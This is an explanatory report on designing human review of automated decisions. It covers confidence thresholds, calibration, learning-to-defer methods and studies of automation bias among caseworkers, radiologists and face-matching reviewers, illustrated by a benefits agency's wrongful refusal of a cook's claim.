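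To get an independent check of the cook's claim, the agency should give the second caseworker the documents but hide his colleague's verdict and reasons until he has recorded his own. The software should enforce this, since reporting systems in British breast screening let second readers reveal the first verdict themselves, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. If the agency sends only proposed refusals for a second check, the second caseworker will also know the first verdict when the file arrives. Mixing in some approvals prevents this, but it means checking more files.

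### Before and after the decision takes effect

The decision to refuse the cook should have no effect until the review is over. If the software sends the letter overnight and the caseworker reads the file in the morning, he can still reverse the refusal, but the cook may already have told her landlord that she cannot pay. When software agents carry out whole tasks, a person who approves the goal at the start has not approved each message or payment that follows, so the agent has to pause for review before any action that is hard to undo.

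A hold delays correct decisions too. If 500 claims arrive each day and each waits two days, 1,000 claims are waiting at any time, many of them from people who need the money. The agency could hold only refusals and release approvals immediately, if it is willing to recover some wrong payments later. It also has to decide what happens when nobody reviews a claim in time. If refusals take effect automatically after ten days, a backlog will cause some claims to be refused without review.

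The log should record the software's output and version, which documents the caseworker had available and which he opened, his decision and reason, and any second verdict. Without this log, the agency may be unable to show that a review took place, a problem Uber had in Amsterdam. A record that someone clicked "approve" does not show what they looked at. But a detailed log contains sensitive information about claimants that the agency has to protect, and lets managers time their staff to the second. A caseworker who knows the log counts opened payslips may also open them without reading them.

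The last part of a review step is to send outcomes back to the people who can use them. If the cook wins an appeal, the caseworker who accepted the refusal should hear about it, and so should the developers, who can correct how the software treats arrears for everyone. Otherwise the caseworker can repeat the same mistake for years. The journal's *Introduction* describes a system built by Te'eni and colleagues (2025), in which people and a machine-learning model gave each other feedback while classifying messages from cybersecurity forums, and both improved over eight rounds.

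Feedback can also change how much people rely on software. In an online experiment on hiring, Dargnies and colleagues (2024) told managers how well their own choices had turned out, and the share who delegated to the algorithm rose from 34% to 50%. This helps if the algorithm chooses better than the managers do, but it doesn't make them better at spotting its errors.

Someone has to establish the right answer before anything can be sent back, and this takes the most resources. Appeals give a biased sample, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. The agency therefore has to investigate some closed claims itself. Developers need to be careful about retraining the software on caseworkers' decisions. If caseworkers accept most outputs without checking, their decisions will seem to confirm the software's mistakes.

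### Training, authority, time and incentives

The same screen can work well in one office and badly in another, depending on workload and management. A caseworker who is allowed to reject an output may still have several hundred files to clear by the end of the day, or a manager who questions every rejection.

Training is often the cheapest of these conditions to change. Spatola wants it to cover how people make decisions as well as how to operate the tool. He reports that in his own research, assistance that gave direct answers was associated with growing reliance, which later made people worse at noticing even obvious errors. If so, an hour of instruction before launch will not be enough. After months of using the software, when their habits have formed, caseworkers could practise on files with planted errors, although this takes them away from real claims.

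Speed targets give caseworkers a reason to accept the software's result, but paying for accuracy does not necessarily make them more sceptical. Greiner and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate Airbnb prices, some with an algorithm's help. Pay for performance increased their effort and reliance on the algorithm. Following good advice is sensible for someone paid by results. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a formal model to argue that better software can lead to worse results from the person and software together, because people have less reason to stay attentive when the software is usually right. A bonus for overrides would be a poor remedy because it would also reward mistaken ones. Rewarding correct decisions on audited files avoids that problem, but the agency has to pay for the audits.

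An experiment at a multinational drug company suggests how much these conditions can matter together. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: A Field Experiment* (Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI tool with the company's sales staff. The researchers classified the staff by cognitive style as adaptors, who in the usual sense of the term prefer to work within established methods, or innovators, who prefer to change them. One group worked as before, and a second received the AI tool in a standard form. For a third, the researchers fitted work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives to each person's style.

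Stockholm School of Economics' *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent* gives the main results:

| Group | Meetings booked | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Tool adapted to the person's style | 40% more | 16% more |
| Standard tool | 20% fewer | 20% less |

Staff with the standard version of the tool did worse than colleagues who carried on without it. Interviews and similar evidence suggested that conflicting and unclear roles were the reason, and the University of Geneva's *Human-Centered AI Enhances Performance Through Tailored Interaction* also mentions disruption to the way people worked. Login data showed that staff with the adapted version changed how they used the tool, which accounted for part of their improvement.

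Selling medicines is different from reviewing claims, and the researchers measured meetings and sales, not errors caught. They also changed four conditions together, so the headline results cannot show, for example, whether training mattered more than incentives. The results also do not show that a benefits agency should sort its caseworkers by personality. But they are evidence against the common assumption that staff who find new software unhelpful will carry on as well as before. An agency that adds a recommendation to its caseworkers' screens, and leaves their targets and duties unclear, could make worse decisions than it did without the software.

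### The cook's claim in two offices

In this illustrative example, two offices each receive 500 claims a day, and each caseworker has 360 minutes a day for reviewing. In the office with the weak review step, the caseworker sees a recommendation and a confidence score, and rejecting the recommendation requires a form and a supervisor's signature. In the office with the strong one, the caseworker reads the documents and gives a reason for every decision. A colleague independently checks the 100 claims that the team proposes to refuse, mixed with 100 approvals.

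| Daily work | Weak version, minutes | Strong version, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 480 acceptances × 1.5 = 720 | 500 claims × 9 = 4,500 |
| Extra steps for rejecting the output | 20 rejections × 18 = 360 | 0 |
| Requests for missing documents | 0 | 50 × 12 = 600 |
| Independent second checks | 0 | 200 × 8 = 1,600 |
| Settling disagreements | 0 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Auditing closed claims and reporting back | 0 | 20 × 15 = 300 |
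| Total | 1,080 | 7,200 |
| Average per claim | 2.2 | 14.4 |
| Caseworkers needed | 3 | 20 |

In the weak office, the cook's caseworker has 90 seconds and no payslip on the screen, so he accepts the refusal. In the strong office, he sees the arrears, corrects her income and reruns the calculation. The software then recommends payment. His note about arrears goes to the developers, who may find the same fault in other claims.

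The weak office's three caseworkers also have time for only 20 rejections a day. If the software is wrong about 10% of claims, it produces 50 wrong outputs a day, so the catch rate cannot exceed 40% even if every rejection is right. A manager who looks only at the low number of rejections might conclude that the software is very accurate.

The strong office needs 17 more people. If it caught 40 of the 50 wrong outputs and the weak office caught 20, each additional catch would take about five hours of work. That is a lot for a claim worth a few pounds, but little if a missed error means someone loses their home. The software got 450 of the 500 claims right, though, and reviewers spend most of the 7,200 minutes reading those. An office that could tell in advance which claims were doubtful could give them the same attention with far fewer staff.

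## Which cases should reach a person?

The three caseworkers in the housing agency's weaker office have about 20,000 minutes a month in total for reviewing. If they look at all 10,000 of the month's claims, they can spend two minutes on each, which is enough to read a recommendation but rarely enough to open three payslips. If they look at 2,000 claims, they can spend ten minutes on each.

Long queues also tire people. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical load is 50. This is only one case, but psychologists have long documented that accuracy falls as a person continues a task that demands vigilance.

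Spending more time on fewer claims helps only if the agency picks the right ones to review. The software alone then decides every other claim, so the agency also needs a lawful basis for automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, or the safeguards that British law now requires.

### A threshold on confidence

Many models attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each output. The simplest selection rule sends a case x to a person when its score s(x) falls below a threshold τ:

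review if s(x) < τ

The threshold only has its intended meaning if the scores are calibrated. Scores are calibrated when, among all outputs with a given score, that same share is correct:

P(output is correct | score = s) = s, for every s

If scores are calibrated, about 700 of 1,000 recommendations with a score of 0.7 should be right. Good scores also have to rank wrong outputs below correct ones. If the software gets 90% of claims right and gives every claim a score of 0.9, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone choose between claims.

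Suppose the software is wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 claims. Caseworkers catch 80% of the wrong outputs they see if they have ten minutes per claim, and 20% if they have two. In both cases, they also mistakenly override 1% of the correct outputs they see. (These rates are invented, and an agency would have to measure its own.) With calibrated scores, 2,000 claims score 0.7 and 8,000 score 0.95, so the first group contains 600 wrong outputs and the second 400. A threshold of 0.9 sends only the first group to review. In the poorly calibrated version, the software also gives 0.95 to 1,200 of those 2,000 doubtful claims, although it is right about only 70% of the 1,200.

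| Selection | Claims reviewed | Wrong outputs among them | Caught | False overrides | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, two minutes each | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 90 | 890 |
| Random, ten minutes each | 2,000 | 200 | 160 | 18 | 858 |
| Calibrated threshold | 2,000 | 600 | 480 | 14 | 534 |
| Overconfident threshold | 800 | 240 | 192 | 6 | 814 |

Reviewing a random selection of claims does hardly better than skimming all of them, so most of the gain comes from choosing the right claims to review. When the software is overconfident, most of that gain is lost, and there are only 44 fewer wrong decisions than with random selection. Caseworkers also receive 1,200 fewer claims than they have time to review, and a manager could easily take the short queue as a sign that the software is doing well.

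The office could drop the threshold and review the 2,000 claims with the lowest scores. If the overconfident scores were 0.93 and the sound ones 0.95, this would recover the whole benefit, because only the order of the scores matters when capacity is fixed. Ranking fails in the example because the software gives both groups the same score. The office would need better scores or another way to find doubtful claims.

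Real scores can be a misleading guide to how many outputs a person should review. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke tried eight set-ups, which differed, for example, in whether the prompt contained examples or asked the model to reason first, and compared the labels with those of human coders. The set-ups were about equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule to review every output with a score below 0.99 would have flagged from 0.9% to 41.0% of the outputs, depending on the set-up.

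The rule was useful with the default set-up. It flagged 36.0% of the outputs, which contained roughly two-thirds of the mismatches with the human coding. Of the unflagged outputs, 83.6% matched the human coding, compared with 69.6% overall. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rule flagged only about 11 questions, so a reviewer would have had almost nothing to check. Yet nearly a third of the unflagged outputs disagreed with the human coding; 68.7% matched, practically the same as in the full set.

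The way the procedure extracted the score partly explains this. It took the highest probability of any valid topic code at one position in the model's text, and if the model reasons first, that position may come before its final answer. Yorke stresses that these scores are not calibrated probabilities, and no reviewers took part. The study covers one task and one model, so its percentages won't apply to a benefits office. The danger is still relevant there, because a developer who rewrites a prompt can empty the review queue without changing the threshold.

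### What a mistake costs

A confidence threshold treats a wrongful refusal that costs someone their home like a £25 underpayment. A cost rule instead compares the loss that review can be expected to avoid with the cost of the review:

review if p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability that the output is wrong, d is the probability that the reviewer catches the error, L is the loss if the error takes effect, and c is the cost of reviewing, including delay. Suppose a review costs £5 and d is 0.8. If a wrongful refusal does £2,000 of harm, the agency should review any refusal with more than about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. For the £25 underpayment, the threshold is 25%. A fuller version would also subtract from the left-hand side the expected harm from reviewers overriding correct outputs.

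The confidence threshold is a special case. As Mozannar and Sontag (2020) explain in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, work going back to C. K. Chow in 1970 assumes that every referral has the same cost, c. The software should then decide only if it is at least 1 − c confident. If an error costs 1 and a referral costs 0.1, the threshold is 0.9.

If more cases pass the cost test than people have time to review, the agency can rank them by the expected loss avoided per minute, p × d × L divided by the review time, and work down the list until the reviewers' time runs out. A claim involving a family trust that takes an hour to review needs six times the expected benefit of a ten-minute claim to rank equally.

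The loss L is hard to set because somebody has to put a price on harms such as losing a home. The choice of whose losses to count also decides whose cases get a reviewer. An agency that counts only its own money will treat a wrongful refusal as a saving and send its caseworkers to look for overpayments. The error probability p also has to be calibrated, because an overconfident estimate of 0.1% would exempt even a refusal from review.

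### Learning to defer

As most organisations would apply them, neither rule accounts for whether the person would do better than the software on that case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed training the model to account for this, a method they called learning to defer. They give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would pass these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide them even though its confidence is low.

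Their training objective adds up the losses of whoever makes each decision:

total loss = Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × model's loss on case i + sᵢ × person's loss on case i]

where sᵢ is 1 if the model defers case i and 0 if it decides. If the person's loss is the same on every case, the objective reduces to the older rule with a fixed cost of referral.

Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of American defendants and of patients, using a second classifier with an extra piece of information in place of a judge or doctor. In one test, they reversed 30% of this classifier's predictions for younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The best combined systems still beat both by passing the second classifier more of the older defendants' cases and fewer of the younger ones'. A rule that looked only at the model's score could not have learned to do this.

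Mozannar and Sontag put the method on firmer mathematical ground. Let h(x) be the model's answer, m the person's answer and y the correct one, and let r(x) be 1 if the model defers. The error rate of the whole system is

E[1{h(x) ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 1}]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The best possible rule is to defer when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x)

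The case goes to the person if they are at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. For example, the model's best answer on a claim with arrears, like the cook's, might have a 70% chance of being right. If caseworkers get 90% of such claims right, the model should defer to them. If the model is also at 70% on a trust claim, but caseworkers get only 60% of those right, the model should decide, although it would be better to find a specialist.

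A computer cannot easily minimise this error rate directly. Mozannar and Sontag therefore added "defer" to the model's list of possible answers and trained it on a substitute:

loss = −log q(y | x) − 1{m = y} × log q(defer | x)

where q is the share of its total weight that the model puts on an answer. The first term rewards weight on the correct answer. The second rewards weight on deferral, but only in examples that the person got right. They proved that minimising this loss leads to the best rule above, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

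One test used small photographs and a simulated person whose answers were drawn from crowdworkers' real labels and were right about 95% of the time. The trained system, combined with this simulated person, reached 96.29% accuracy. A system that estimated the model's and the person's confidence separately and compared them reached 95.09%. The trained system labelled 52% of the photographs itself and got 99.2% of those right. The gain is real but modest, and the task didn't require anyone to read a case file.

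To train such a system, an agency needs the correct answers for past cases and a record of what people decided, ideally without seeing the software's output. An office that has always shown the recommendation first only knows how its caseworkers perform under the recommendation's influence. Mozannar and Sontag reduced the number of human decisions needed by using labels for 5,000 photographs to predict where people would err on another 50,000, but 5,000 independent decisions is still a lot to ask of a benefits office. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method by Nguyen and colleagues, from the same year, that can be trained even when some human decisions are missing and that also limits how many cases each person receives.

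Reviewers' performance can also change within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of women without cancer they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. A rule trained on their average performance would send them too many cases late in the morning and too few early on. Mou and colleagues therefore let the deferral rule depend on the time and the person's recent record. Zhang and colleagues make it depend on how many cases the person has already had, so each deferral affects whether the next one is wise. They also set upper and lower limits on the total.

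Both groups report better results than with a fixed rule, but mostly in tests with simulated people. For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took a pattern of fatigue from real radiologists and exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. When they replayed the actual answers of three people who had labelled photographs, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 3.8 points, and the smallest gain could have been chance. Mou and colleagues also point out that the system gets feedback on a person's accuracy only from the cases it defers to them, so if it stops deferring to someone who is tired, it has no way to detect that they have recovered. They suggest sending that person an occasional extra case to check. They also warn that employers could use the records of each person's accuracy to monitor staff.

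A more basic objection is that learning to defer gives each case entirely to either the software or the person. In *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), the correct answer depends on two facts. The software knows one, such as a patient's vital signs, and the doctor can learn the other by asking about the patient's history, so whoever decides alone is missing one. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) discusses an alternative in which the person always decides and the system selects what to show them. It describes a method by Ma and colleagues (2023) in which the software estimates how likely the person is to be right about a case. If the person is more likely to be right than the software, the software withholds its recommendation or shows it only after the person has made their own judgement. This keeps a person in every decision, but that person still has to read every case.

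### Flags and ordinary checks in a food-benefit simulation

Selection can pick out a particular line within a file as well as the file itself. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated both kinds of selection for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income American households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of those benefits themselves, so they have a strong reason to catch errors before benefits are paid.

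The simulation compares two ways of directing reviewers. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and the reviewer searches chosen parts of each file, such as earned income. In the second, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that differ from the payslip.

Chohlas-Wood assumes that the software flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged to them. If reviewers get through every flag, they therefore fix 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the detectable errors. Reviewing flags fixes none of the errors the software can't detect. For example, if an applicant never mentioned a second job, the file probably contains nothing for the software to flag.

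An ordinary check takes ten minutes for each part of a file, while checking a flag takes five. It succeeds only half the time, but when it does, it corrects every error in that part, including errors the software could not have detected. Suppose that 70 of 100 errors are detectable. Reviewers who check all the flags fix about 45 errors and fail to correct about 11 others that were flagged. The software never flags the other 44. If those 44 are all in files without flags, ordinary checks of the parts that contain them would fix another 22.

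In the combined version, reviewers check all the flags first and then search unflagged files in order of risk. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, flags alone brought 19 below 6%, risk scores alone 25, and the combination 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time. The combination fell short only in the District of Columbia, which needed to remove 57% of its error dollars. It removed 55%, partly because nobody searched a flagged file for further errors. A slower procedure that allowed such searches brought all 27 below 6%.

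These results come from a simulation in which no language model read a case file and no reviewer checked a flag. The simulation applied assumed rates of detection and correction to real payment errors that state auditors had already found. Simulated reviewers can fail to correct an error but never introduce one, and the data leave out people who were wrongly refused.

Chohlas-Wood also tested other assumptions. Raising the software's detection rate for detectable errors from 80% to 100% increased the number of successes for flags alone only from 19 to 21. Changing which kinds of error counted as detectable moved that number between 14 and 27. The cost advantage fell from about seven times to 2.8 times if ordinary checks succeeded 80% of the time. But it remained under every variation, so the case for combining the methods looks fairly strong, provided that the software can find real discrepancies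 at close to the assumed rates.

### Errors that never reach review

With a threshold of 0.9, the cook's claim would not reach a caseworker, because the software recommended refusal with 94% confidence. The score does not show that the claim is doubtful, because the software does not account for the possibility that her June pay includes a one-off payment.

Even perfect calibration leaves many such errors. In the earlier example, 5% of the 8,000 confident outputs are wrong, as their scores imply, so 400 wrong decisions never reach a caseworker. The caseworkers miss only 120 in the claims they read. If the office measures its catch rate on reviewed claims, it will report 80%, although it has caught 480 of 1,000 wrong outputs, or 48%. The developers get the same distorted view, because they receive corrections only for claims on which the software had low confidence.

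Running several models and reviewing only their disagreements can also miss cases that need a person. Yorke's eight set-ups all gave the same label to 908 questions, and on 191 of these the shared label differed from the human coding. Some of those 191 questions fit more than one topic, so the coders weren't necessarily right. But a reviewer who saw only the questions on which the set-ups disagreed wouldn't have seen any of them.

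The agency can detect confident errors by sampling. Suppose it draws 200 claims a month at random from those above the threshold and checks them as carefully as the doubtful ones. If a share p of the claims above the threshold is wrong, the standard error of the estimate from n claims is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 5% and n at 200, this is about 1.5 percentage points, so the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 2% to 8%. In the overconfident version of the example, the true error rate above the threshold is 8.3%, and one month's sample might not reveal the problem. Six months of samples, or 1,200 claims, narrow the range to about 1.2 points either side, which is enough to reveal it. This assumes that the checks find every error. If caseworkers miss some, the software will look better than it is.

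Sampling high-confidence claims takes time that reviewers could use to catch more errors among doubtful ones. At ten minutes per claim, they catch about 48 errors in 200 doubtful claims and about 8 in 200 high-confidence claims. The agency therefore catches around 40 fewer errors a month in order to learn which errors get past its threshold.

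## How many of the software's errors do reviewers catch, and why do they miss the rest?

The housing agency assumed in its calculations that caseworkers with ten minutes catch 80% of the wrong outputs they see. Researchers testing real people have found catch rates from about 20% to more than 90%. The rate depends heavily on what evidence reviewers have apart from the output, and on whether they see the software's answer before they start to look.

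### What a reviewer can check an output against

A reviewer can recognise an error only if something other than the output points to the right answer. The amount of such evidence varies a good deal between errors.

| Kind of error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction with the file | The software adds a digit to the nurse's income | The payslip |
| Missing context | The software treats three moves in a year as a sign of an unreliable tenant | A caseworker who recognises the addresses as women's refuges |
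| Error of perception | The software matches the faces of two strangers | A careful look at the two photographs |
| Wrong prediction | The software rates a borrower as safe, and he defaults two years later | Nothing on the day of the decision |
| Pattern across cases | The software refuses too many self-employed applicants | A comparison of many files |

Contradictions should be the easiest to catch, because comparing two figures takes little skill once the reviewer has opened the document. Missing context is harder to catch, because every document in the tenant's file is consistent with the output and the caseworker has to know something the file does not contain. With a face or an X-ray, all the evidence is in the picture, but the reviewer can misread it as the software did.

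Reviewers can't check a prediction against the outcome, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. A loan officer can catch errors in the facts behind a risk score, but she can't check whether the borrower will repay. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) distinguish diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle know the right answer, from prognostic ones, where some uncertainty remains no matter who decides. They note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, in cockpits and hospitals for example, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns prediction.

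A reviewer who reads every file well may still miss errors that only show up as a pattern across files. Many discriminatory outputs are errors of this kind. For example, each refusal of a self-employed applicant may look reasonable, and an officer who sees six of them in a month cannot tell that the total is too high.

### Matching faces without seeing the software's answer

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how well untrained people catch errors of perception. Face-recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Operators usually set the threshold by the false match rate, the share of pairs showing different people that the software declares to match. A stricter setting means a higher threshold and fewer false matches.

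The researchers took four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy and found the thresholds at which each had false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. These four thresholds define three bands of similarity. For each algorithm, the researchers chose the three highest-scoring pairs of different people in each band from about nine million comparisons of passport-style photographs. They added three pairs in which both photographs showed the same person.

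Each of 801 volunteers judged the 12 pairs for one algorithm, on a seven-point scale from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same. The volunteers had no time limit, and most finished within ten minutes. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

| Band | False match rate | False matches accepted | Catch rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower security | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1.81 |
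| Medium security | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | about 90% | 1.70 |
| Higher security | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 79% | 1.24 |

(The 10% for the medium band follows from its d'.) The volunteers recognised only 67% of the true matches. In Edakoth and colleagues' figures, the share of false matches that people caught fell from 91.5% to 79% at the strictest setting, so the share they missed more than doubled. Their discussion overstates this as a drop of more than half in the detection rate.

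The measure d' (read "d-prime") describes how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart, whatever their general inclination to answer yes or no. Suppose that every pair of photographs gives the reviewer some impression of likeness. The impressions from true matches form one bell curve and those from false matches form another, lower on the scale, and d' is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. At zero, the reviewer is guessing. The formula is

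d' = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of true matches that reviewers accept, F is the share of false matches that they accept, and z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For the lower band this gives z(0.67) − z(0.085) = 0.44 + 1.37 = 1.81. For the higher band it gives 0.44 + 0.81 = 1.25, or 1.24 before rounding.

A stricter threshold removes the less similar false matches and leaves those that are harder for reviewers to catch. Suppose the software compares a million pairs of different people. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 it declares 1,000 false matches, and at 1 in 100,000 it declares 10. Those 10 are the pairs the algorithm rates as most similar, and people and algorithms agree about similarity often enough that reviewers find them similar too. The stricter setting is still much safer, because reviewers who missed 21% of 10 errors would let about 2 through,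 while reviewers who missed 8.5% of 1,000 would let through about 85. But review adds less to a strict system than to a loose one, and an agency can't assume that a catch rate measured at one setting applies at another.

If 10 of 1,000 claimed matches were false, and those 10 came from the higher band, reviewers would catch about 8 of them at the rates in the experiment. They would also reject 327 of the 990 true matches, so only about one rejection in 40 would be right. No police force or border agency would tolerate this for long, and its reviewers would probably become readier to accept matches. With d' fixed at 1.24, the formula shows how many fewer false matches they would then catch.

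| Reviewers' inclination | False matches caught, of 10 | True matches rejected, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the experiment (accept 67% of true matches) | 8 | 327 |
| Readier to accept (accept 95% of true matches) | 3 | 50 |

The reviewers in the lower row can tell same from different exactly as well as those in the upper row. The two groups differ only in how alike two items must look before they say "same".

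The 67% is almost certainly too low for everyday work, since the researchers chose the true pairs with the lowest scores. They also showed each volunteer nine false pairs and only three true ones, and acknowledge that this may have encouraged people to answer "different". All the photographs were of good quality, unlike many that the police have to use. The 801 volunteers judged only 39 different pairs in total. Each algorithm had three false pairs in each band, so one pair of unusually similar strangers could shift its result noticeably. This makes it uncertain whether some algorithms suit human review better than others. In the higher band, d' ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 across algorithms, but that difference should be tested with many more faces before anyone buys software because of it.

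Most importantly, Edakoth and colleagues never told the volunteers what the algorithm had decided, because they wanted to measure people's ability without its influence. In most workplaces, reviewers open a case because the software has declared a match, so they already know its decision.

### Reading mammograms with the answer on the screen

In several experiments, radiologists have seen the software's verdict. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that the researchers described as coming from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

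| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is in effect a catch rate, and even the most experienced group caught fewer than half of the errors. The gap between the middle and right-hand columns probably overstates how much wrong advice harms someone who would otherwise have read the image alone, because good advice presumably raised the scores in the middle column. The experiment also didn't use a real product. As *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out, the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice that they believe comes from software.

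In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to examine 60 cases without help. Six weeks later, the readers examined the same cases with a commercial product's marks on the images. The software had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers detected a median of 71% of these cancers when working alone and 39% when using the software.

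In 14 other cases, the software had marked something suspicious on the mammogram of a woman without cancer. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these women with the software and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such image, on which the software had given its marks suspicion scores of 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged this woman without the software, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

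A false alarm also gives an experienced reader something to examine and dismiss, whereas the software marks nothing when it misses a cancer. Less experienced readers seem to find false alarms harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain. When the software raised a false alarm, the share of readings that the inexperienced group rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among the very experienced, it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

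The study from England was also small. Ten readers and 14 missed cancers are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers describe the work as a pilot. Two-thirds of the women in the test had cancer, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening. All the readers did the rounds in the same order, although practice would more likely have raised the second score than lowered it. These limitations still make it hard to dismiss a drop of 32 percentage points, which is consistent with the earlier experiment with radiologists of every level.

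Radiologists do not always defer to software. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial of about 55,000 women, software served as a third reader alongside two radiologists. According to DOTmed, a trade publication, clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the software and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist, even though the software identified cancer at a higher rate. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a concern that radiologists in the trial agreed too readily with wrong flags and not readily enough with correct ones. The same group can therefore show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, and an average rate of agreement would hide both.

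### Faulty scores on a child-welfare hotline

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

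After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had made some database queries return zeros, for instance for a family's past contact with welfare services. As a result, the tool had shown some incorrect scores, though most were only slightly off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and examined 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

The workers used the tool but did not always follow it. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. They investigated 66% of all the cases that carried the label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the wrong labels, even though each override meant going to a supervisor.

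Workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and 15% of the rest. A "wrong" score here means only one that differs from what the model would have shown if it had been working properly, but the visits suggest that the workers had recognised real need and not merely guessed the model's answer.

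The workers were much better than the radiologists at noticing what the software had missed because they had evidence that it lacked or had garbled. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and had time to look things up. De-Arteaga and colleagues identify these conditions from their analysis and from talking to staff, but could not test them separately. A frightening report over the telephone is also hard to ignore, whatever the score, while a worker who suspects that a score is too high has to find reassuring evidence and then persuade a supervisor. This may be why workers corrected underestimates at most levels of the scale, but clearly corrected overestimates only at the top.

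Workers caught errors in single cases but did not discover the fault that caused them. The screen showed a score but not the facts it was based on, and the researchers think workers might have detected the fault if they had seen those facts. The researchers also see a risk that workers shown a summary of the facts would have trusted it and stopped opening the records.

Reviewers' own views may also lead them to correct errors in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite work on judges in Maryland, who sometimes received sentencing recommendations that contained human mistakes. The judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

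### Anchoring and inattention

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* reports an experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan that tested how far mammography readers anchor on advice they see first. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists review 200 mammograms, and secretly falsified the software's advice on 30% of them. When the radiologists saw the false advice before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%), according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

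In other readings, the six readers recorded their own verdict before seeing the advice. They still abandoned a correct verdict for the false advice in 61 of 180 readings, or 33.9%. Recording a verdict first is supposed to protect against anchoring, but it hardly did so here. The two figures measure slightly different things and come from six people in one hospital, so they only suggest that deference to software can be as much of a problem as whether people see the advice before or after judging. Adding explanations roughly halved both rates. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, still calls reading the image first the cheapest protection available, and it at least leaves the hospital a record of the correct first verdict.

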